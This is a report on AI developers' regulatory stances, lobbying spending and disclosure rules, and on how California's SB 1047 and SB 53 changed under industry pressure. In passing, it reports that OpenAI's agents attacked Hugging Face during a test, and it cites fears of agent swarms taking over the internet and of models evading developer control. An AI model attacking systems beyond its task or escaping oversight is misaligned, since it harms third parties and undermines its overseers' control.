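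OpenAI has since partly returned to its earlier position. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, which developers would raise only as they prove their safeguards. The agency Altman proposed in 2023 would have provided both a government role and a means of enforcement, but Parekh points out that the new proposal names neither.

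Within a year, Anthropic went from asking for transparency to asking for much stronger regulation. In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block an unsafe model. He gives the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model as the main reason for the change.

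The bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress was weaker than the essay's proposal. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the terms of the leaked draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft left out automated research, which the essay had included. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

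An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the proposals the company had been making since June. Safety advocates were furious. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the bipartisan bill from Obernolte and Trahan, and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. The main problem is the word "imminent", because officials may know that a model can help to design a pathogen without knowing of anybody who is about to try. Within days, Anthropic promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

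In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) asks for far more. He wants the government to be able to block internal training runs as well as releases, and he wants the law to set a "speed limit" on using AI to build better AI. Parekh calls the proposed system close to a licence to train. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

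### Open-weight models

A government can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, though it can order a company to switch off one that runs on the company's own servers. Any power to block dangerous models can therefore cover open-weight models only if it applies before release, and developers who publish their weights have good reason to fear it.

In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering limits on open-weight models, Nvidia organised a public letter defending them, which Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, summarises their argument that open models widen access, strengthen competition and help security, so governments should address real risks through targeted measures. Slater adds that many safety proposals are based on the false assumption that a single company controls what happens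 to its product after release. California's legislators changed some of their rules after open-source developers pointed this out.

According to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had become news, and Anthropic never signed. Anthropic denies wanting a ban on open-weight models, but Masnick thinks its conditions would remove most of what makes them useful.

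These positions mostly follow what each company sells. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open model, whereas Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released its weights. Meta was for years the best-known American advocate of open models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called them "the path forward" in 2024. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. xAI has published the weights of some older Grok models after moving on to newer ones.

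### The September 2026 call to slow down

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) urged the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI's agents had recently attacked Hugging Face during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. He argued that an extra year or two would give researchers time to make such systems safer, because current models are finally capable enough for researchers to study these problems in them.

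Dario Amodei's plan to slow AI development has three steps. Each developer would first give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on progress, and finally governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*.

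The next step may break antitrust law, because competitors would be agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

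On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of subscribers. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, in breach of section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain competition. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

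The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Companies may lawfully copy one another as long as each decides for itself, so Altman's promise to match Anthropic's evaluators is weaker evidence than Lehane's remark about working together. If the companies did work together, they might have done so only on testing, which is easier to defend than a shared limit on progress. If they did agree to such a limit, good intentions may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a public safety defence from an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding.

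Jointly asking Congress to limit the pace of AI development carries much less antitrust risk for developers than agreeing on a limit among themselves. Since a 1961 case about railroads that campaigned against truckers, the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims, even when the companies want a law that hurts their competitors.

Opinions differ on whether developers need an antitrust waiver. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even clearly useful cooperation, such as joint safety testing. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse and argues that companies can hold safety talks under a different structure. A US waiver also would not exempt developers from European competition law.

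Musk responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Huang and Zuckerberg instead played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products, according to *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Their approach needs no waiver, but it doesn't help a developer who would like to slow down and fears losing customers to a company that won't. On 29 September, President Trump sided with them, promising never to "stifle" AI, and announced a voluntary accord with the companies. Altman said the same day that OpenAI was already pacing itself, which sometimes meant not training a model.

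### Whether regulation protects incumbents

Andreessen Horowitz and its political allies believe that regulation entrenches incumbents, as Gage (2026) explains in *The AI factions*. A large developer can afford lawyers and safety staff that a start-up cannot. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, but it also has stakes in OpenAI and xAI, so it does not speak only for small companies.

In a reply on X, which the newsletter The Code reproduced, Amodei wrote that the rules Anthropic supports disadvantage frontier companies and help smaller ones, and that California's SB 53 completely exempts companies below $500 million. This overstates the exemption, because smaller companies that train frontier models are exempt only from the heavier duties.

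Amodei also argued that pacing would hold back only the very best models while others caught up. That argument holds if the law limits whichever company is in front. In November, however, he preferred capability thresholds, which require a developer to have matching safeguards before its models exceed a given level of capability. A challenger would have to meet the same requirement when it reached that level later, probably with less money to spend on safety.

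David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. They do, but a thriving industry can still have very few companies. Boeing and Airbus dominate the market for large airliners, the industry Amodei takes as his model. The enormous cost of designing an airliner may explain their dominance better than safety rules do, and it is similarly uncertain whether cost or safety rules would do more to limit the number of companies in frontier AI.

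The incumbency argument would be stronger if developers deliberately kept models just below a legal threshold, or if compliance took a much larger share of a challenger's budget than of a leader's. It would be weaker if new companies kept reaching the frontier in places with binding rules. California's law has been in force for less than a year, which is too short to tell. Google and Meta are incumbents and have mostly asked for lighter rules, which counts somewhat against the argument.

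### Whether safety advocacy is a commercial strategy

*Anthropic Armageddon*, an op-ed in the Washington Examiner, claims that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Karpf (2026) argues more carefully in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic was winning the race when he called for a slowdown and was preparing to go public.

Amodei openly says that safety helps Anthropic compete. In his November essay, he describes telling new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Rivals then became more interested in those practices. He calls this a "race to the top". Because it depends on safety being good for business, a commercial benefit proves little about his sincerity, and cases where safety and profit conflict are more useful evidence.

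The leaked bill is evidence for the critics, because Anthropic asked for weaker powers in private than it had in public. Anthropic's embedded evaluators count in its favour, since they could report something embarrassing. It has also begun observing a 14-day version of its proposed speed limit, which is a modest sacrifice, but a real one in a close race. Supporting a rule that hurt it more than its competitors would be stronger evidence in its favour. The critics would have a stronger case if Anthropic dropped a safety proposal as soon as it fell behind.

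Its opponents also have interests. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that developers could use for research, which would have directly reduced demand for Nvidia's chips. Meta has less to gain from a slowdown if it would rather catch up. Critics can question the motives of every company in this debate, so that argument can't settle which policy is right.

### Whether strict rules would hand the lead to China

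If American developers stop to run tests and Chinese ones do not, the Chinese companies may catch up. Amodei acknowledges this risk and says that losing to an authoritarian state would be a disaster. He proposes slowing development at home while denying China advanced chips. In his June essay he credits US export controls with much of the American lead and asks Congress to tighten them.

Huang opposes such controls, which reduce Nvidia's sales. He argues that America gains influence when developers around the world, including in China, build on American technology. Amodei replies that AI will matter more for military power than ordinary technology exports do. Both men appeal to the race with China, but the policies they support would have opposite effects on Nvidia's revenue.

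China requires security assessments for public AI services, which weakens the claim that any binding regulation would make the United States lose the AI race. But the assessments do not apply to models that companies use only internally, so an American limit on training would slow developers in a way that Chinese law does not.

Some rules would also delay developers much more than others. Publishing a safety plan might take a few employees some weeks, while stopping a training run could set a developer back by months. The argument would be convincing if the gap between the best American and Chinese models closed faster after a strict rule took effect, with no change in China's supply of chips. Customers who switched to Chinese models during a delay and stayed with them would be further evidence. The 18 days when Anthropic's Fable was unavailable offer a small test of this, although many of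 its customers could have moved to OpenAI or Google instead.

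## Direct lobbying and what the disclosures show

AI developers' lobbying has grown quickly in Washington and, as far as the records show, in London. US records give a dollar total for each company, and British records list ministers' meetings. Neither usually shows what a company asked for.

### How a company lobbies

Anthropic's lobbying over chip exports is a useful example because the company has a clear aim (keeping advanced chips out of China) and several bills in Congress bear on it. In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic had seven in-house lobbyists, some of whom had worked in Congress or the White House. It has also used outside firms, which can offer contacts that its own staff lack. Legis1, a lobbying-data service, names three of these firms. OpenAI also uses both kinds of lobbyist. In the third quarter of 2025 it had four in-house lobbyists and used the law firms DLA Piper and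 Akin, Legis1 reports. It has since hired policy staff from Meta, TikTok and Google, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry’s All-Out Influence Approach* (2026).

Lobbyists ask for meetings, typically with the staff of the committee handling a bill and the officials who would carry it out. A congressional aide often covers many subjects and has little time for any of them, so lobbyists bring short written briefings and sometimes the exact wording of an amendment. An amendment of a few words can change a bill's effect if it alters a definition or adds an exemption.

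The drafts that companies write for lawmakers rarely become public. The bill that Anthropic wrote for Congress became public only through a leak. *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), by the reform group Issue One, alleges that Meta tried to insert language into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from child-safety and privacy claims. Lobbying reports cannot confirm the allegation because companies do not have to attach the text they propose.

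Companies also answer public consultations. In early 2025 the Commerce Department invited comments on a rule about AI chip exports, and Anthropic's lobbying reports still list that rule. The comments are public, so they are good evidence of what a company officially wants. But the company knows rivals and journalists will read them, and may make its less popular requests elsewhere.

A trade association can lobby for a position that a well-known company would be embarrassed to support openly, and its disclosure report does not show which member wanted it. TechNet and NetChoice, which represent technology companies, spent $440,000 and $60,000 respectively on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One.

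Anthropic signed its lobbying report for April to June on 20 July, the filing deadline. A meeting in early April could therefore stay out of the public record for more than three months, and a committee might already have voted by then.

### What governments publish

In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies with in-house lobbyists to file a report every quarter. The report estimates the company's total lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000 and lists the issues and bills, the chambers and agencies its lobbyists contacted, and the lobbyists' names. The company does not have to name the officials they contacted, give the dates of meetings or state whether it supported a bill. An employee counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact and spending at least 20% of their working time on lobbying over three months.

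Britain publishes much more about meetings but almost nothing about money. Government departments list ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject. The statutory register of lobbyists covers only consultants who lobby for paying clients, so Google's own employees can lobby a minister without appearing on it. At most 4% of the organisations in the departmental lists are on the register, according to Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026).

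The European Union has a joint Transparency Register for the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Companies declare which EU laws they want to influence, how many people work on this and roughly what it costs. They must register for certain kinds of access, such as meeting a commissioner, so large companies have a strong reason to sign up. Commissioners, senior officials and members of the Parliament also publish their meetings with lobbyists. Companies report their costs annually and in bands, though, so a company could spend more in the months before a vote without its entry visibly changing.

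The EU system comes closest to combining the American and British records, because a researcher can compare a company's declared budget with the officials it met. The American system is better for following spending over time.

### What the companies spent

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. This was 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter. The watchdog puts the three companies' spending since the start of 2024 at about $37 million, roughly half of it in 2026.

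These totals may count some money twice. A 23% rise to $7.5 million implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies themselves reported a total of only $4.4 million for that quarter. The watchdog may have added the fees that hired firms report separately, which a company with in-house lobbyists should already include in its own total. The same problem probably affects the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*, which puts Anthropic's spending at $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025. Anthropic's own filing listed $840,000, according to LegiList's copy of the official data. The growth rates are safer to use than the totals, as long as the counting method stayed the same.

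The figures below are the amounts that each company reported.

| Company | Third quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $1.01 million | $1.56 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $0.92 million | $1.02 million | $1.20 million |
| Meta | $5.8 million | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |

Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports. In the second quarter it spent more than Nvidia, which reported $1.25 million. Anthropic did not register its own lobbyists until March 2024, about a year after it first hired an outside firm.

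Meta still spends far more on lobbying than either developer. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that it spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, the most of any big technology company. But Meta also lobbies on children's online safety, privacy and energy, and US lobbying reports give one total for all of a company's issues, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of the $5.9 million went on AI.

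Estimates for the whole industry have the same weakness. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* calculates that lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, a record. Many clients probably also hired those lobbyists for other matters, and a hospital chain or a bank can lobby on AI without developing it.

Established companies have increased their spending much less. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, close to their usual levels, according to a Financial Times report that Digi.no summarises in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Lobbyists told the Financial Times that AI companies faced more political fights and were building a permanent presence in Washington. Some of the growth therefore comes from newcomers building lobbying departments like those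 Google and Microsoft already had.

Issue One tracks 11 technology companies and their main trade associations. Together they spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year before. Six of the companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, up from 307 in the first, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). That is about three lobbyists for every five members of Congress. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for 111 of the 324. Some of these lobbyists work for firms with dozens of clients, so the count does not mean that all 324 work full time for the six companies.

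### The issues they listed

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists more than a dozen bills, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act, which both concern chip exports, and bills on military AI, children's safety and AI's effect on jobs. The company also listed general AI legislation and standards, cybersecurity, energy, health care and "distillation" (training a model on another model's outputs). It also listed military procurement and "acceptable use policy", the subject of its long dispute with the Pentagon.

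Axios reports that OpenAI disclosed lobbying on copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy in the same quarter. OpenAI's disclosures can be much briefer than Anthropic's. In its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), which covers the end of 2025, the entry for the computer industry is a single line: "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". The same line could describe lobbying to strengthen a safety bill or to defeat it.

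Lobbying disclosures can name an agency without showing why lobbyists contacted it. Anthropic (2026) reported contacts with the House, the Senate and the White House in the first quarter, and added the Commerce and Treasury departments in the second. Commerce runs chip export controls and also issued the June order against Anthropic's models. The lobbyists may have contacted Commerce about either matter or both, and the report doesn't specify which.

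### AI lobbying of British ministers

Transparency International UK counted 42 AI-related lobbying contacts in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. It searched official records for AI-related meetings with UK ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament. At the UK level, the meetings were concentrated in the Treasury and the departments for technology, business and culture.

The Scottish data make the total harder to interpret because Scotland's lobbying register covers ordinary members of its parliament, whose Westminster counterparts are not in the data. This probably matters little for the trend. The researchers found only 103 Scottish meetings since 2022, so most of the contacts in 2025 must have been with UK ministers.

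Growing interest in AI could explain much of the rise. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so most politicians had no reason to discuss chatbots for nearly all of the base year. By 2025, a minister meeting a bank or a university would often talk about AI, and an official writing the one-line description of the meeting would be more likely to mention it. The government also wanted such meetings because it was trying to attract data centres. The count covers every organisation that discussed AI, so the eleven-fold rise in contacts does not imply that lobbying by developers grew as much.

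It would help to know how many of the 500 meetings were with developers and how many the companies requested. If developers' share of all ministerial meetings had grown as sharply, general interest would be a weaker explanation.

The content of the Scottish meetings is more troubling than the total. In 63% of them, lobbyists argued for wider use of AI or for more infrastructure such as data centres, and only 9% discussed risks. Growing interest in AI cannot easily explain that imbalance, because interest grew among critics too. Part of the explanation may be that companies were proposing large data centres in Scotland and needed political support for them.

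Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* finds a similar imbalance for data centres across the UK. Between July 2024 and June 2026, 84% of ministers' stakeholder meetings on the subject were with businesses or their trade associations. Ministers met no environmental organisations and two community groups, both after the government had decided to put an "AI Growth Zone" in their area. A majority of business meetings is unsurprising, since ministers have to talk to the companies that would build a data centre, but hearing from residents only after the decision is harder to defend. Spotlight on Corruption wants a pause on new data centres, but its figures come from official records that anyone can check.

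### What the figures miss

US federal reports need not include lobbying over state laws such as California's and New York's, so researchers have to look for that spending state by state. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that Anthropic first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025. The governor was then deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act. Some companies' federal totals do include state lobbying, because the law lets them use tax definitions of lobbying when they add up their costs. Anthropic uses the narrower federal definition, so its total is not strictly comparable with theirs.

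Chief executives often spend less than 20% of their time lobbying, in which case the law does not require their companies to list them as lobbyists, though the companies should still include the cost of that time in their reported totals. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, reports that OpenAI worked with the White House on the executive order on frontier AI that President Trump signed in June 2026, and that Sam Altman was due to meet administration officials and lawmakers of both parties after the signing. Half an hour with Altman may matter more to a senator than months of visits from a lobbyist. Anthropic did not include Dario Amodei among the seven lobbyists it named for that quarter.

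Informal contact is the biggest gap in the British records. Ministers do not have to report WhatsApp messages, emails or unplanned phone calls from lobbyists. Transparency International UK cites Palantir, a data-analysis company that lobbied a health minister over WhatsApp about using its software on patients' records. The exchange became public only because a campaign group made a freedom of information request.

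Special advisers, the political staff whom ministers appoint, do not have to declare their contacts with lobbyists. The Guardian reported in May 2026 that the prime minister's business adviser had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large US technology companies. Transparency International UK's count does not include these meetings. In Scotland, lobbyists must register a video call with a minister, but not if they switch off the camera.

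Money for think tanks and university research can also influence policy without appearing in a lobbying report. A company can pay for a study whose author later briefs officials, and the author may sincerely agree with the company. Organisations worried about AI risk also fund this kind of work. One of them, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which is linked to a major funder of AI safety work, lobbies directly as well. It filed two US reports for the second quarter of 2026 showing $110,000 each. Legis1 notes that neither gave an area of interest. The organisation also works on other causes, so the money may have had nothing to do with AI.

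The political money that companies and executives put into elections is in separate records, and it can be much larger than their lobbying budgets.

### Why dollars do not measure influence

Lobbying reports show how much was spent on salaries and fees, not whether the lobbying changed anyone's mind in government. In the summer of 2025, Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) observed that Nvidia was winning major policy fights in Washington while spending less than other technology giants. Nvidia had just obtained the government's agreement to resume selling one of its chips to China. Its chief executive had good access to the president, and its chips mattered to trade negotiations, neither of which required much spending on lobbying.

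A company can also spend more on lobbying because it is in trouble. Anthropic's lobbying spending hit a quarterly record just as the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw two models. It had to contact more officials in response, which raised its spending. In such a case, comparing spending with results would make lobbying look harmful to the company.

Adding up the companies' spending is also a problem when they want opposite things. Anthropic and Nvidia disagree about chip export controls, so some of the $7.5 million paid for lobbyists to argue against each other. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the watchdog Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That is too sweeping, as the watchdog itself notes that some companies favour more oversight. His claim is closer to the truth if he meant that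 organisations with no commercial interest in AI can rarely match the companies' spending.

Spending totals are still useful because they are a reasonable guide to how much lobbying an organization can do. A company that pays for 86 lobbyists, as Meta does, can follow dozens of bills at once and be present when staff settle a detail late in the process, while a charity with two lobbyists has to choose among them. A sudden rise in spending can also help journalists decide where to look.

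### Proposals for fuller disclosure

Transparency International UK wants the British and Scottish governments to close the loopholes it found, which would mean recording lobbyists' messages and calls as well as meetings, and covering contact with special advisers. Spotlight on Corruption asks for detailed monthly data on meetings with AI companies, above all meetings that involve special advisers. Reformers have also long wanted the UK register to cover in-house lobbyists.

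British governments have resisted that last change, arguing that it would add little. If a minister's diary lists a meeting with Google, the public already knows whose interests the visitor represented. The register covers consultants because their clients may be hidden. The governments' argument holds for meetings that appear in the diary, but not for a special adviser's meeting or a WhatsApp exchange.

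Another objection is that wider rules burden small organisations. A technology company can give the paperwork to its legal department, while a local charity might stop contacting ministers altogether. A spending threshold would remove most of this burden by exempting groups such as residents opposing a data centre, while still covering the company building it.

One idea in the United States is to lower or abolish the 20% threshold, so that reports name executives who lobby only occasionally. This could also require a university researcher who briefs Senate staff twice a year to register as a lobbyist. Some experts would then probably stay away, and officials would depend even more on the companies. A rule limited to senior executives of large companies would avoid this problem.

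Congress could also require companies to report whom they met and what they wanted. Canada already makes lobbyists file monthly reports of many conversations with senior officials, including the official's name. Ireland asks lobbyists what result they were seeking. Either rule would have shown whether Anthropic went to the Commerce Department about chips or about its own models. Companies can fairly object that some conversations need to stay private temporarily, such as when a developer warns officials about an unfixed security flaw. A short reporting delay in those cases would protect the information and still make the lobbying public.

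Constitutional objections to disclosure rules are stronger in the United States than in Britain because of the First Amendment. A duty to report contacts with officials is easier to defend than a duty to report every donation to a think tank, which would intrude on research and public debate. Stricter rules may also push lobbying into channels they do not cover. If formal meetings become public within a month, an adviser and a lobbyist can talk at a dinner instead, and no register is likely to record all such conversations.

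## How bills changed in California, New York and Congress

Letters to legislators often show what a company asked for, which US lobbying reports do not. In 2024 the largest AI developers wrote to California's lawmakers about SB 1047, a safety bill, and anyone can compare their requests with the bill's later text. A match does not prove that a company caused a change, because academics, start-ups and members of Congress sometimes wanted the same thing.

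### SB 1047 in early 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. By the summer it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required their developers to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed their yearly certificates of compliance, and lying in one would have been perjury. The state could have sued a developer for breaking these rules even if nobody had been harmed.

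The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then made it stricter, proposing outside audits of developers starting in 2028. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) reports that the committee also recommended wider protection for whistleblowers, shortly after current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had publicly asked for it. Meta, Microsoft and Google wrote long letters about the bill but said little about whistleblowers.

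### What the companies asked for

Meta complained in a June letter that developers would have to meet standards that did not exist, because nobody had agreed on how to test a model for safety. The letter also called the duties on open-source providers "unrealistic", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta, which was then giving away its Llama models, argued that developers would stop giving models away if they had to answer for every use of their code. Google warned that California would become one of the "least favorable jurisdictions" for AI in the world. It formally opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, while Meta registered only "concerns", according to a legislative analysis cited in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*.

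Anthropic made the most detailed requests. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) refused to support the bill as it stood and proposed reducing it to a "safety core". Each developer would publish a safety protocol but decide its contents. The state could punish a company for not having a protocol, not following it or lying about it. If a catastrophe happened, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer shared the liability.

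Anthropic based this on its own experience. Its leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. Officials who had never built models would probably make worse mistakes, and a law would make those mistakes hard to correct. The proposal's weakness is that it relies on the threat of a lawsuit after a disaster. No company could pay for the damage of a pandemic, so the threat may deter developers less than the size of the harm would suggest.

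On 21 August OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill. In its letter, it argued that the federal government should handle biological and nuclear risks because they are matters of national security, and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. The federal bills it named as alternatives would have supported the US AI Safety Institute, research and education, but would not have placed comparable duties on developers. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) reports Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticize a single provision". He had a point, since OpenAI objected to any state regulation of frontier models and no amendment could have satisfied it.

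### The August amendments

Wiener amended the bill on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, describes the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which backed the bill. Many of them match Anthropic's letter closely:

- Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division and dropped a rule that would have made cloud companies and developers charge uniform prices.
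- He limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk, and removed the reference to perjury.
- "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases, with the quality of a company's safety protocol as one factor.
- Developers would record their specific tests before releasing a model instead of before training it.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model would have no duties under the bill. Anthropic had suggested $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater.

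Wiener kept other provisions that Anthropic wanted to remove or soften. Cloud companies would still have had to check customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a violation before any harm occurred. The amended bill moved the Frontier Model Division's main powers to another state agency and let that agency write binding rules for auditors, whereas the division could only have given them advice.

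Wiener, the bill's sponsor, said that with the amendments he had "addressed the core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. A letter signed by more than 130 start-up founders, claiming that the bill could send software developers to jail, probably also helped to get rid of the perjury language. On 8 August Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) asked Wiener to protect open-source developers, who benefited from the $10 million exemption.

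A week after the amendments, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company now believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but was not certain. The amendments did not win over the other opponents. In CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition led by the state chamber of commerce told legislators that the bill was "fundamentally flawed" and that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it.

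### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed SB 1047 on 28 August, by 41 votes to 9 according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the bill by then would have made developers liable mainly for harm or imminent threats, but it still would have required them to be able to switch off any model they controlled.

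In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He warned that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a system used sensitive data or made critical decisions. His point about small models matches an earlier argument by business groups opposed to the bill, who said that small companies could build dangerous models.

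But Newsom rejected OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He had also heard from opponents who didn't sell AI products. Academics at seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California had written against the bill, according to CalChamber (2024), which was campaigning against it. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had objected in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill too. Newsom was also worried about the state's economy, and at an AI event in May he had warned legislators against overregulating.

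The companies that opposed SB 1047 got the veto they wanted, but so did these academics and politicians. The veto message alone doesn't show whose opposition mattered most.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's June 2025 report nevertheless favoured some regulation. It recommended that developers disclose their models' risks and report incidents, and it supported independent evaluation. It described, as a warning, how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer.

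SB 53, which Wiener based on this report, left out the shutdown requirement and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. He narrowed the bill further in September 2025. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists 13 such changes, made "to address opposition concerns". This is unusually direct evidence of influence because it comes from the legislature's staff.

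The recorded opponents were mainly trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. The state chamber of commerce, TechNet and another technology association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. Meta and Google are not on the committee's list of positions. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that opponents made their case mostly in Wiener's office and less in public than the year before.

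Several of the September changes moved toward what these groups wanted. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, though the trade groups still called it excessive for a paperwork error. They had also worried about trade secrets, and developers no longer had to publish assessments of models they used only internally. The changes also removed audits that an earlier draft would have required from 2030. That removal is harder to justify on the merits, because the governor's experts had stressed independent evaluation.

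Wiener raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million a year, though both the trade groups and the expert report objected to judging a model by its developer's size. They cited DeepSeek as a small company with a powerful model. OpenAI, Google and Meta all earn far more than $500 million, so the change helps only smaller companies. Opponents of SB 1047 had often argued that it would hurt such companies.

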